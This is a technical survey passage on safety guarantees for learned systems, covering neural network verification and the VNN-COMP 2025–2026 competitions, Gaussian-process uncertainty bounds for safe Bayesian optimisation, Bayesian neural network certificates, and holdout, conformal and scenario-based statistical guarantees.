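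No complete method can be fast on every ReLU network unless P = NP, because even a small network can encode a hard logic problem. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true or false values for variables that satisfy a list of clauses, such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a hidden neuron that computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃) outputs 1 if this clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network has one such neuron for each clause, and its first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of their outputs.

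The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which a second output, y₂, is used to rule out. For each variable, two more neurons compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, and y₂ is the sum of these differences over all variables. The clauses have a solution exactly when some input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0.

A verifier that can always tell whether such an input exists can therefore solve 3-SAT, to which every problem in NP reduces. The question is also in NP, because anyone who knows which neurons are active at a counterexample can use linear programming to confirm that one exists. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is thus NP-complete, even with one hidden layer.

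*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of networks built from 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables. Four tools solved all 100 instances within the time limit. NP-completeness is about how the difficulty of the hardest cases grows with problem size, so a given network may be much easier to verify.

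### The limit of single-neuron relaxations

In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed that existing verifiers based on linear programming fit one framework, which replaces each neuron separately with a convex region. They used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds this framework allows for ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs. These bounds were not much better than those of fast verifiers, which suggested that better algorithms for linear relaxation had little left to gain. A gap remained between what verifiers could prove safe and what attacks could break.

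A network with two neurons has the same problem. Let

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

with both inputs between −1 and 1. The true maximum is 2. Intervals give 4 and the triangles give 3. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both neurons receive 1, and each triangle permits an output of 1.5. No other choice of lines helps, since the triangle is already the smallest convex region for a neuron considered as a function of one number.

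*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcomes this limit by treating each neuron as a function of all its individual inputs, not only their weighted sum. In the example, the first neuron cannot exceed 1 + x₂ because x₁ is at most 1, and the second cannot exceed 1 − x₂. These bounds add up to 2, which is the exact maximum. In the paper's experiments, a fast propagation algorithm using the tighter relaxation verified more cases than the strongest possible algorithm restricted to triangles.

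Branch and bound also gets past the 2019 limit. If a verifier splits on the signs of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, it obtains four linear cases, none of which exceeds 2. Cutting planes are extra inequalities that hold for the real network but exclude combinations that the separate triangles allow, such as the inequality that the two neurons add up to at most 2. α,β-CROWN, which won the competition in 2025 and 2026, combines CROWN's backward substitution with splits and cutting planes on a GPU. The limit still applies to each relaxation that considers neurons one at a time, but the tool uses such relaxations as one step in a search.

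Developers can also make networks easier to verify through certified training, which adds a verifier's bounds to the training loss and so favours networks with tight bounds. Ladner and colleagues give results for six such networks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one network classifies 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN can prove that 66.0% stay correct when each pixel changes by up to 2/255. A network trained for changes of 8/255 classifies only 57.2% correctly and has 35.5% certified.

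Verification time now affects these comparisons. A wider network trained for 2/255 is more accurate, at 85.4%, but is certified on only 60.3% of images. α,β-CROWN reached its 1,000-second limit on 14.3% of images for the wide network and 6.6% for the narrower one. If all the unresolved images were robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the narrower one 72.6%, so the results don't establish which network is more robust.

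### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP runs all tools on rented machines of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout earns nothing. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. A second track, with six benchmarks and 245 instances, was for benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants voted for. The largest group, about ten benchmarks, tests image classifiers. Others involve aircraft collision avoidance, malware detection, power grids, databases, chatbots and the remaining life of aircraft parts. Two concern closed-loop stability or safety, and their proposers fold the controller and the physics into one network so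 that ordinary verifiers can handle them. One of these uses a trained approximation of a quadrotor's physics, and the proof covers only that approximation. Tools that follow a closed loop through time have their own competition, ARCH-COMP.

α,β-CROWN won the main track with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points. It decided 3,164 instances, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, and it decided every instance in the second track. Vibecheck came second with 2,279 points and 92% of instances. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and it received no penalties. PyRAT and NeuralSAT followed, with 79% and 78% of instances.

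In 2025, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, seven tools competed on 16 main benchmarks, and α,β-CROWN decided about 95% of the instances. The overall shares are hard to compare because the organisers added benchmarks. On five benchmarks that appeared in both years, α,β-CROWN decided these shares:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input numbers | 2025 | 2026 |
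|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| VGGNet16 (photographs) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 100% | 100% |
| TinyImageNet (small photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| Vision transformers (CIFAR-10) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 62.5% | 61.5% |

Some benchmarks draw new instances each year, which may explain part of any year-to-year change. Still, the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGGNet16, the largest network in the competition, has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN decided all 18 of its instances, although only a single pixel could vary in some of them. Transformers multiply and divide quantities that all depend on the input, and straight lines bound these operations less tightly than they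 bound ReLU.

ACAS Xu was once a hard test. Verification originally took seconds to days, and some instances never finished. In 2026, three tools decided all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

The 94% does not measure the share of practical problems that verifiers can solve. The proposers of the CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks removed the images that plain CROWN could already verify, which makes the benchmarks harder than a random sample. They also removed nearly all transformer images that an attack could break. Some proposers simplified their networks so that verifiers could handle them. The transformers, for example, have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of images correctly.

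The SuperSimple entry gives some idea of how much the search contributes, because it runs an attack and then CROWN and α-CROWN without any splitting. It decided 46% of the main track's instances but produced only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN.

### Rounding errors

The theorems behind these methods concern real numbers, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 equals 0, while (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 equals 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) explains that the result of a sum therefore depends on the order of its terms and on the number of bits. A GPU and a CPU that add a layer's terms in different orders can produce slightly different outputs for the same network and image.

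Rounding errors in a verifier's arithmetic can invalidate a certificate, because a slightly misplaced bound can make a failed proof appear to succeed. A verifier can prevent this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers describe their tool as sound in floating point on CPUs, though in 2026 it ran on a machine with a GPU.

The other is the deployed network, which does not compute exactly the function the verifier analysed. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that the usual file formats for networks hide number types and numerical optimisations. To find out whether small errors can add up to a failure, an engineer has to analyse the code that runs the network. General software verifiers can reason about such code in principle, but they do not scale to large networks. According to the paper, practitioners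 instead use testing or models with infinite precision, which are unsound for this purpose.

An engineer could also prove that the output stays within the limit by a margin larger than the largest possible rounding error. This requires a bound on that error for the hardware and software in use, and properties that hold by a smaller margin cannot be certified.

### When a counterexample counts

Rounding also affected the scoring of the 2025 competition. The organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another, so they published two sets of results. One accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property with no tolerance when the organisers ran it, and the other allowed a tolerance of one millionth.

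The choice of rule changed the scores substantially. Under the strict rule, the tool NNV ranked first on CIFAR-100, with claimed proofs for 190 of 200 instances. α,β-CROWN earned points for counterexamples on 29 of the same instances, so on at least 19 of them the rule awarded points for both a proof and a counterexample. With the tolerance, 19 of NNV's claims became errors, and its score fell from 100 to 0. Across the whole main track, the tolerance raised the number of answers counted as wrong from 62 to 495.

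A tolerance also has a drawback, because it changes the property being checked. If a verifier proves the original property and another tool finds an input that violates only the loosened one, both are right. For 2026, the organisers required a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly, and computed its output with a fixed version of a standard program. If that output violates the property exactly, the counterexample counts and can overturn another tool's proof. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but no other tool loses any. Two tools can therefore both score for contradictory answers in borderline cases. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise and acknowledge that no verdict on such cases is independent of the implementation.

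### Planted counterexamples

Ordinary bugs can also make a verifier unsound, and they are hard to notice when nobody knows the right answer. In 2023, the tool Marabou reported proofs for every instance of the vision transformer benchmark. No other tool could find a counterexample, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) address this in *SoundnessBench* by training networks with known flaws. They train each network to misclassify a random point near an image by a small margin and to resist attacks everywhere else nearby, so that a verifier's preliminary attack misses the flaw and the actual proof procedure has to run. They then discard any flaw that a stronger attack can find. The resulting 26 networks have 206 hidden counterexamples, mixed with ordinary instances so that developers cannot assume that every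 property is false. A verifier that claims to prove a flawed instance must have a bug. The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

A version of SoundnessBench has since joined the competition. In 2025, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all 50 instances, while NeuralSAT and CORA together claimed 30 proofs. All 30 claims earned points under the strict rule but counted as errors under the tolerant one. In 2026, NeuralSAT received eight penalties on this benchmark and α,β-CROWN received one. A penalty can be for an invalid counterexample rather than a false proof. Agate, a new entry, received 955 penalties, and its developer traced invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out.

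The transformer benchmark still has the weakness that hid Marabou's error. Nearly all breakable images were removed in advance, so the benchmark could hardly expose a false proof. In 2026, a tool called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and no tool found a counterexample. ACT may be right, but it received ten penalties on other benchmarks. It still received full credit for its claimed proofs, and α,β-CROWN's score fell to 61.5 because ACT had set the maximum.

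### Statistical answers scored as proofs

Some tools in the competition can return results without proving them. NNV normally computes sets of reachable outputs, but for large networks and inputs it can switch to conformal prediction, which gives only a probabilistic guarantee. SobolBox samples inputs and searches for the most extreme outputs, and its developer describes its "safe" verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound".

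Both competition reports include these descriptions but score the answers as if they were proofs. A "safe" verdict earns 10 points whichever method produced it, and the results tables don't separate verdicts by method. NNV's 190 claims on CIFAR-100, for example, may well have come from its conformal method. In 2025, SobolBox reported 795 proofs on a benchmark of sentence classifiers. With the tolerance, 403 of its answers on that benchmark counted as errors.

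The scoring even makes statistical answers worthwhile. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so a tool gains on average by answering "safe" whenever its chance of a penalty is below 1 in 16. Its chance of being wrong can be higher, because a false claim is penalized only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. A tool can therefore gain points with an error rate of several percent, which would be far too high for a collision-avoidance system.

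In the long term, the organisers want to require every "safe" verdict to come with a proof that a separate program can check. Such a check would catch bugs like Marabou's without anyone having to find a counterexample. The requirement would also exclude verdicts based on sampling, because a sample leaves most of the input set unexamined and so cannot prove safety.

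## Using a Bayesian posterior as a safety guarantee

A Bayesian posterior ranks by probability the models that a feasible set leaves unranked. This ranking often makes it possible to certify a system when the worst-case bound is too wide, but it depends partly on the analyst's choice of prior.

Control engineers often use Gaussian process regression to get a posterior over an unknown function. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which a physical model predicts the next state and a Gaussian process learns the model's remaining error from data. The engineer then designs a controller that is safe for every error function within a band around the estimate. The real system is safe if the true error function lies in that band, so the guarantee depends on making the band wide enough to contain it.

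### Prior, kernel and posterior

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, under which the values at any finite list of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The kernel k(x, x′) is the covariance between the values at x and x′. A popular choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp( −(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²) ),

where ℓ is the length-scale. Inputs much closer together than ℓ have almost the same value, and inputs several length-scales apart have almost independent ones.

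With this kernel and a prior mean of zero, the analyst starts with a standard deviation of 1 everywhere. After readings y at n inputs, the posterior mean and variance at x are

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y and σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x).

K holds the covariances between the n inputs, k(x) holds those between x and each input, and λ is the assumed noise variance. Suppose λ is 0.01 and the only reading is 1.0, at x = 0. The mean there is 0.99 and the standard deviation is 0.10. One length-scale away they are 0.60 and 0.80, and three length-scales away the posterior is almost the same as the prior. The formula for σ does not contain the readings y, so with a fixed kernel, a reading far from the model's prediction moves the mean but doesn't widen the band.

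### One point or every point

At any single x, the band μ ± 1.96σ contains f(x) with a posterior probability of 95%. But if a vehicle passes through 20 states far enough apart that the values of f are nearly independent, the probability that the band contains f at all of them is only about 36% (0.95²⁰). An analyst can easily fix this part of the problem by laying a grid of 1,000 points over the inputs and requiring 99.995% at each, which gives at least 95% for all of them together. This raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 4.06, and the band also needs an allowance for how much f can change between grid points.

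The other part is harder, because these percentages are averages over functions drawn from the prior. Suppose the true function equals 5 in a region with no readings. Even the wider band reaches only 4.06 there, so it misses the function in every data set. The prior gives values that extreme a probability of less than one in a million, so they barely affect the Bayesian calculation, but an engineer with one aircraft has one fixed f. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, stress that such intervals have their stated probability only under the Gaussian process model.

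Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, argue that robust control needs a frequentist bound, in which f is fixed and only the data are random:

P( |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x) for all x ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The formulas for μ and σ stay the same, but they no longer represent a belief. β must be large enough for the statement to hold for every f that meets the assumptions.

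### The terms of β

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, take a value for β from the doctoral thesis of Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori. With one correction, it is

β = B + (R/√λ) · √( ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).

B is an upper limit on the norm of f, a measure of its size and roughness. R is the noise level, meaning the tails of the noise are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R. Half the logarithm of the determinant is the information gain, which measures how much the readings reveal about f under the model. It grows with the number of readings, and faster in higher dimensions. A stricter δ has little effect because it enters through a logarithm.

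The two parts of the sum bound two sources of error. Even with perfect readings, μ would only estimate the function between them, with an error of at most Bσ(x). Noise then shifts μ by at most σ(x)/√λ times a quantity that does not depend on x, and the square root bounds that quantity for all sample sizes at once. Because the bound depends on x only through σ(x), it covers every input, including those an algorithm picks after seeing earlier results.

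The correction is to Equation 7 in the paper, which has 2 ln( det(I + K/λ)/δ ) under the root and so counts the logarithm of the determinant twice. The next line sets this equal to ln det(I + K/λ) − 2 ln δ, which is right only if the determinant has an exponent of ½. The misprint is safe because it only makes the band wider than necessary. If the logarithm of the determinant is 20 and δ is 1%, the root comes to 7.0 instead of 5.4. The 2021 paper has an error that can make the band too narrow, because its version of β lacks the factor 1/√λ. If the assumed noise variance λ is close to zero, μ nearly equals each noisy reading while σ at that input is almost zero, so the band misses the true value.

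B limits the RKHS norm. The RKHS, or reproducing kernel Hilbert space, is the space of functions that a kernel can build. A function made of kernel bumps, f(x) = Σ aᵢ k(x, xᵢ), has the squared norm Σ aᵢ aⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ), summed over all pairs. The norm is large for functions that take large values or change quickly relative to the length-scale. With the squared-exponential kernel, a function that falls from 1 to −1 within one length-scale has a norm of at least 2.3, and one that does so within a tenth of a length-scale has a norm of at least 20.

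Later bounds keep B but reduce the noise term. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026) bounds the two errors separately, since noise matters little in regions without readings. In tests with up to 1,000 readings and three input dimensions, its uncertainty regions were always smaller than those from the thesis bound. Its bounds also cover noise with heavier tails, but they still need the right kernel and a valid B.

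### SafeOpt

SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, uses the band to run experiments safely. An engineer might use it to tune the controller of a flying robot without ever trying a setting that makes it crash. The unknown f(x) is the performance of setting x, and a setting is safe if f(x) is at least some threshold h. The engineer supplies at least one setting known to be safe and a limit L on the steepness of f. Each round then has four steps:

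1. The algorithm computes the lower bound μ(x) − βσ(x) and the upper bound μ(x) + βσ(x), and keeps the tightest bounds found so far.
2. It adds a setting x′ to the safe set if the lower bound at some safe x, minus L times the distance from x to x′, is still at least h. If h is 0 and L is 2, a lower bound of 0.6 at x certifies everything within 0.3 of it.
3. Within the safe set, it picks out the settings that could turn out to be the best and those that could, with a good result, certify new ones.
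4. It tries whichever of these has the widest interval, and updates the posterior.

No trial is unsafe as long as the band contains f, so a valid β makes the whole run safe with probability at least 1 − δ. Engineers found the older formulas for β too conservative or too awkward to compute. All the implementations that Fiedler and colleagues knew of used a shortcut instead, often a constant such as 2, 3 or 4.

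To test the shortcut, they generated 100 random functions of one variable with a norm of 10, and ran each version of SafeOpt 10,000 times on every function. With β = 2, the worst function led to 2,862 unsafe runs out of 10,000. With the computed β, the true norm and δ = 1%, no run was unsafe on any function. They also tried norm bounds that were too small and too large:

| | β = 2 | B = 2.5 | B = 10 (true norm) | B = 20 |
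|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs, average over functions | 3.95% | 0.86% | 0% | 0% |
| Unsafe runs, worst function | 28.62% | 13.38% | 0% | 0% |
| Runs that never got started | 1.93% | 3.16% | 30.40% | 68.34% |
| Final performance | 88.75% | 88.76% | 82.45% | 76.69% |

The second column shows why an average is a poor test. SafeOpt with B = 2.5 averages 0.86%, below the 1% limit, but the limit applies to each function separately, and on the worst one SafeOpt fails 13 times as often as allowed. The last two columns show the downside of safety. Even with the true norm, 30% of runs never got started, and doubling the bound raised that to 68%. With the true norm, the guarantee would have permitted up to 10,000 unsafe runs in the million, but there were none, so the computed β is itself quite conservative.

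A separate test of the band suggests why the failures occurred. With β = 2, the band failed to contain the function in 27% of data sets on average, and the failure rate varied greatly between functions. The readings came only from inputs between 0 and 1, but the test checked the band for inputs from −2 to 2. Far from any reading, the band with β = 2 allows only values between −2 and 2, while a function with a norm of 10 can reach 10.

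### Why the norm is hard to know

An engineer may know the largest force a motor can produce, or how fast that force can change, but the RKHS norm depends on much more. For the squared-exponential kernel, it adds up the function's content at every frequency, with weights that grow very rapidly as the frequency rises. A friction force that jumps when the direction of motion reverses is common, yet its norm is infinite. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that nobody can currently derive a reliable bound on the norm from ordinary engineering knowledge.

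Measurements can't provide an upper bound on the norm either. Exact readings give a lower bound, which is the smallest norm of any function that passes through them, but a narrow spike between two readings can make the norm arbitrarily large without changing either reading. And as the experiment with B = 20 shows, an engineer who picks a very large bound may end up with an algorithm that doesn't move.

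The kernel is also a guess. Fiedler and colleagues repeated their experiment using a Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions, with the true norm but a length-scale four times too long. They report unsafe trials in 12.57% of all runs, but in only 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. An average cannot exceed the worst case, so one of these figures must be wrong, though both are far above 1%.

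### Replacing the norm bound

Fiedler and colleagues propose Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization (LoSBO). It certifies new settings using the steepness limit L and a bound on the noise, by the same reasoning as the set-membership bounds of Milanese and Novara. The Gaussian process is used only to choose which certified setting to try next, so a bad kernel can waste trials but can't make one unsafe. In the main experiment, LoSBO had no unsafe runs, almost always got started, and reached a final performance of 90.9%, better than any version of SafeOpt.

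That comparison makes the method that doesn't need the norm look somewhat better than it would in practice. The experimenters set L, the limit on the function's steepness, by measuring the slope of the true function on a fine grid and adding 10%, which nobody can do with an unknown function. Still, SafeOpt received the same L and needed the norm as well. A steepness limit also has a physical meaning, so an engineer can argue about whether it is plausible.

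Others estimate the norm from data. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) generates thousands of random functions that fit the readings, averages their norms and adds a margin for sampling error. On example functions with a true norm of 1, the resulting bound was 5.71 after 5 readings and 1.71 after 50. The method assumes that the average norm of the random functions is at least as large as the true norm. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail, especially when the true norm is large, the readings are few and the user has set too low a limit on the random coefficients. The user therefore has to guess that limit instead of B, although the readings can partly correct the guess. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) obtains a tighter estimate and proves that the whole optimization algorithm is safe, whereas PACSBO guaranteed only the norm estimate.

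Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, estimate the norm by extrapolation instead. As the readings become denser, the smallest norm that fits them rises towards the true norm, and for some kernels the rate of convergence indicates how smooth the function is. They fit a curve to the rise and take its limit as the estimate. The method assumes that the function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires and that the engineer can sample it safely and without noise. The sampling assumption is realistic when the function is a slow computer calculation that a faster one will replace, but not when each reading requires a flight test. The method also excludes the squared-exponential kernel. Its theory describes what happens as readings become ever denser, so an extrapolation from a finite number is still an estimate.

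Zhang and colleagues drop all assumptions about the shape of the safety function and accept some unsafe trials. Their algorithm raises β after an unsafe trial and lowers it a little after a safe one. If there are too many unsafe trials, β becomes infinite and the algorithm can use only the settings known to be safe from the start. Because it can always fall back on these settings, the share of unsafe trials stays within a chosen limit whatever the function looks like. With a limit of 10% and 50 trials, up to five may be unsafe. If the safety readings are noisy, the method also needs a known limit on the tails of the noise, and the guarantee holds only with probability 1 − δ. Allowing some unsafe trials could suit a search through candidate drug molecules, one of their examples, but would hardly suit an aircraft.

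To handle a wrongly chosen kernel, Fiedler and colleagues (2021) assume a known limit on the difference between the true kernel and the chosen one, and widen the band accordingly. They tested this with a true length-scale of 0.2 and an assumed one of 0.5. For 13 of the 50 test functions, the ordinary band failed more often than the allowed rate of δ = 0.01%. The widened band never failed, but its average width was about 97. The test functions apparently had a norm of 2, which confines their values to between −2 and 2, so a band of width 4 would have covered them without any data.

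The same paper claims that too short a length-scale does no harm. The claim is too strong, because the norm depends on the kernel. Replacing a length-scale of 0.5 with 0.2 can multiply the norm by up to (0.5/0.2)^(d/2), where d is the number of inputs. With one input, a norm bound of 2 would have to rise to about 3.2 for the guarantee to hold.

### Boxes of safe weights

For a Bayesian neural network, no formula gives P_safe, the posterior probability that the weights are safe on every input. Wicker and colleagues compute a lower bound. They draw a set of weights from the posterior and put a box around it in which each weight can vary by some multiple of its standard deviation. Then they pass intervals or linear bounds through the layers, as a verifier does for an ordinary network, but with the weights varying as well as the inputs. If every output within the resulting bounds is safe, so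 is every network in the box. When the weights are independent Gaussians under the posterior, the probability of a box is a product of one-dimensional probabilities. The sum of these box probabilities over non-overlapping safe boxes is a lower bound on P_safe.

Suppose a network has a single weight w and outputs wx for x between 0 and 1, and outputs up to 1 are safe. If w has a posterior mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, then P_safe is 99.4%. The box from 0.1 to 0.9 passes the check and contributes 95.4% to the lower bound on P_safe. A second box from 0.9 to 1.0 raises the bound to 97.1%. A box from 0.9 to 1.1 would fail and contribute nothing, although half of it is safe.

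The 2020 paper applied this to aircraft collision avoidance and handwritten digits, with networks of up to millions of weights, and the 2023 follow-up added traffic signs. Verifiers have handled far larger networks, but only with fixed weights. Uncertain weights make verification much harder. A box that extends three standard deviations either side of the mean in each weight holds 99.7% of the probability for one weight, but 7% for a thousand independent weights and almost none for a million. To hold 95% for a million, it must extend about 5.4 standard deviations either side. In practice, a large network can therefore get a high bound only if its posterior is so narrow that varying the weights within even such a box hardly changes the output.

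The posterior is almost always an approximation, since exact calculation is infeasible for all but very small networks. A common method, variational inference, fits an independent Gaussian to each weight and so ignores correlations. Suppose two weights have a correlation of 0.95 and the output is their sum. The fitted distribution makes the output's standard deviation 4.5 times too small, so a limit that appears to have a 0.13% chance of being exceeded has a 25% chance. The boxes are still correct, but their probability is calculated under the fitted distribution. The true P_safe could be lower than the calculated value by as much as the total variation distance between the two distributions (the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event), which is usually unknown.

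How much this matters depends on how the network is used. If the deployed system draws its weights from the fitted distribution, that distribution is part of the system, and the certificate applies exactly to how often a drawn network is safe. If the network models a vehicle's dynamics, the certificate is a claim about the vehicle and depends on both the prior and the approximation being right. Many systems instead average the predictions of many networks. The 2023 paper provides a separate certificate for the resulting decision because P_safe does not cover it.

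### Soundness on average and for a fixed truth

Suppose an analyst certifies a system whenever the posterior probability that it is unsafe is at most η. If the true systems are distributed according to the prior and the noise model is correct, then on average at most a fraction η of the certified systems will be unsafe. The bound holds for each data set that leads to a certificate, so it also holds on average across them. It still holds if the analyst chose experiments based on earlier results or stopped when the result looked good. The guarantee requires an exact posterior, and it can fail if the prior is wrong or conditions change after the data were collected.

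To hold for a fixed true function, the certificate needs an added assumption, such as a valid B together with the right kernel. The prior cannot supply B, because the squared norm of a function drawn from a Gaussian process with the squared-exponential kernel is a sum of infinitely many squared standard Gaussians, which is infinite with probability 1. Almost all the functions that the Bayesian guarantee averages over are therefore outside the space that the frequentist bound covers, and an analyst who believes the prior still has to get B from somewhere else. The weight boxes have no counterpart to β, so as claims about a fixed vehicle they depend entirely on the prior and the approximation.

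Whether an average is good enough depends on where the prior comes from. A manufacturer that has measured the brakes of thousands of cars can use the distribution of those measurements as the prior for the next car. At η = 1%, about 100 of every 10,000 certified cars could then be unsafe, and the manufacturer can decide whether that is acceptable. For a single prototype, there are no fleet measurements to use, so the reliability of the 1% figure depends on the engineer's judgement in choosing the prior.

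## Guarantees from random tests: holdout, conformal and scenario methods

An engineer without a credible error bound or prior can still test randomly drawn cases and count the failures. Suppose a learned component predicts a car's stopping distance from its speed, its load and the road surface, and the car keeps that distance plus a margin from whatever is ahead. A failure is a stop longer than the prediction plus the margin. The engineer wants a PAC-style certificate that the failure rate is at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ.

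Three common methods derive a guarantee from random tests. The holdout method tests a margin that the engineer has already fixed, conformal prediction sets the margin from the test results, and scenario optimisation computes it along with the rest of the design. All three assume that test cases and future cases are independent draws from one distribution.

### The holdout method

The engineer draws M fresh cases that played no part in training and counts the failures, k. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the largest failure rate at which k or fewer failures would still have a probability of at least δ:

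p_max = max { p : Σ_{i=0}^{k} C(M, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(M−i) ≥ δ },

where C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of M. With no failures this reduces to 1 − δ^(1/M), which gave the 0.3% for the 1,000 clean stops in the braking example. Three failures in 1,000 would have raised the bound to 0.77%. The method looks only at passes and failures, so a network with a million weights needs no more tests than a formula with two.

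To show a failure rate of at most 1% with δ = 10⁻⁶, the engineer needs 0.99^M ≤ 10⁻⁶, which takes 1,375 tests without a failure. A plan that tolerates one failure takes 1,661. The engineer has to choose M in advance, because someone who keeps testing until they get a good bound may reach it by luck.

Reducing δ takes far fewer extra tests than reducing ε. At δ = 5%, 299 tests are enough, and making δ 50,000 times smaller takes 4.6 times as many. Making ε ten times smaller takes ten times as many. *Scen-Opt* (Wooding, Garatti and colleagues, 2026) gives 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ as typical choices of δ. At that level the risk of an unlucky sample hardly matters, and the practical question is whether ε is low enough.

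### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction chooses the margin from data:

1. Train the predictor on one part of the data and set aside m calibration cases.
2. Give each calibration case a score, here the actual stopping distance minus the predicted one.
3. Choose an error rate α, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and take the one at position (1 − α)(m + 1), rounded up.
4. Use that score as the margin.

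If the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any rank among the m + 1 scores, so it exceeds the margin with probability at most α. With 99 calibration cases and α = 1%, the margin is the largest calibration score, and a new case has one chance in 100 of exceeding it.

Ninety-nine cases are far fewer than the 1,375 the holdout method needs, but this 1% is an average over calibration sets as well as over new cases. The failure rate of a given margin depends on which 99 cases were used to calibrate it. If no scores tie, the rate is above 1% for 37% of calibration sets and above 3% for 5% of them. A company that recalibrates for every car can rely on the average, since good and bad margins even out over the fleet. If it installs one margin in all its cars, the whole fleet has that margin's failure rate, which may be above 1%.

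A training-conditional guarantee covers the calibration set in hand. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, showed that the ordinary procedure already provides one. If r calibration scores lie above the margin, its failure rate is at most ε with confidence 1 − δ, provided that

Σ_{i=0}^{r} C(m, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(m−i) ≤ δ.

For ε = 1% and δ = 10⁻⁶, this again takes 1,375 cases if the margin is the largest score and 1,661 if it is the second largest. Vovk also gives a simpler formula, based on Hoeffding's inequality, but it would require more than 69,000 cases here. There is little reason to use it, because the exact sum is easy to compute.

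### Scenario optimisation

Some designs have several adjustable numbers, such as a margin that rises with speed and load. The engineer draws N cases, called scenarios, and solves

minimise c(x) subject to g(x, zᵢ) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, N.

Here x holds the d design variables, c is a cost such as the average margin, and g(x, z) is positive if design x fails in case z. Both functions must be convex in x. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved that

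P( failure rate of the solution > ε ) ≤ Σ_{i=0}^{d−1} C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i).

The number of variables, d, matters because at most d scenarios, called support scenarios, would change the solution if removed. If a new case breaks the design, it would be a support scenario if the engineer solved the problem again with all N + 1 cases. By symmetry, the chance that the new case is a support scenario is at most d/(N + 1), so the average failure rate is also at most d/(N + 1). The theorem goes beyond this average and bounds the failure rate at a stated confidence level.

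In one of Campi and Garatti's examples, an analyst draws 1,650 points from an unknown distribution and finds the narrowest straight strip that contains them all. The strip has three variables (width, slope and height), so it contains at least 99% of the distribution with confidence of about 1 − 10⁻⁵. The best earlier bound gave a confidence of −47.4, which is meaningless.

With ten variables, ε = 1% and δ = 10⁻⁶, the theorem requires 3,260 scenarios. Shortcut formulas ask for more. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) uses

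N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + d),

which gives 4,764. Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized methods for design of uncertain systems*, reduced the factor of 2 to 1.59, which, with d − 1 in place of d, gives 3,628.

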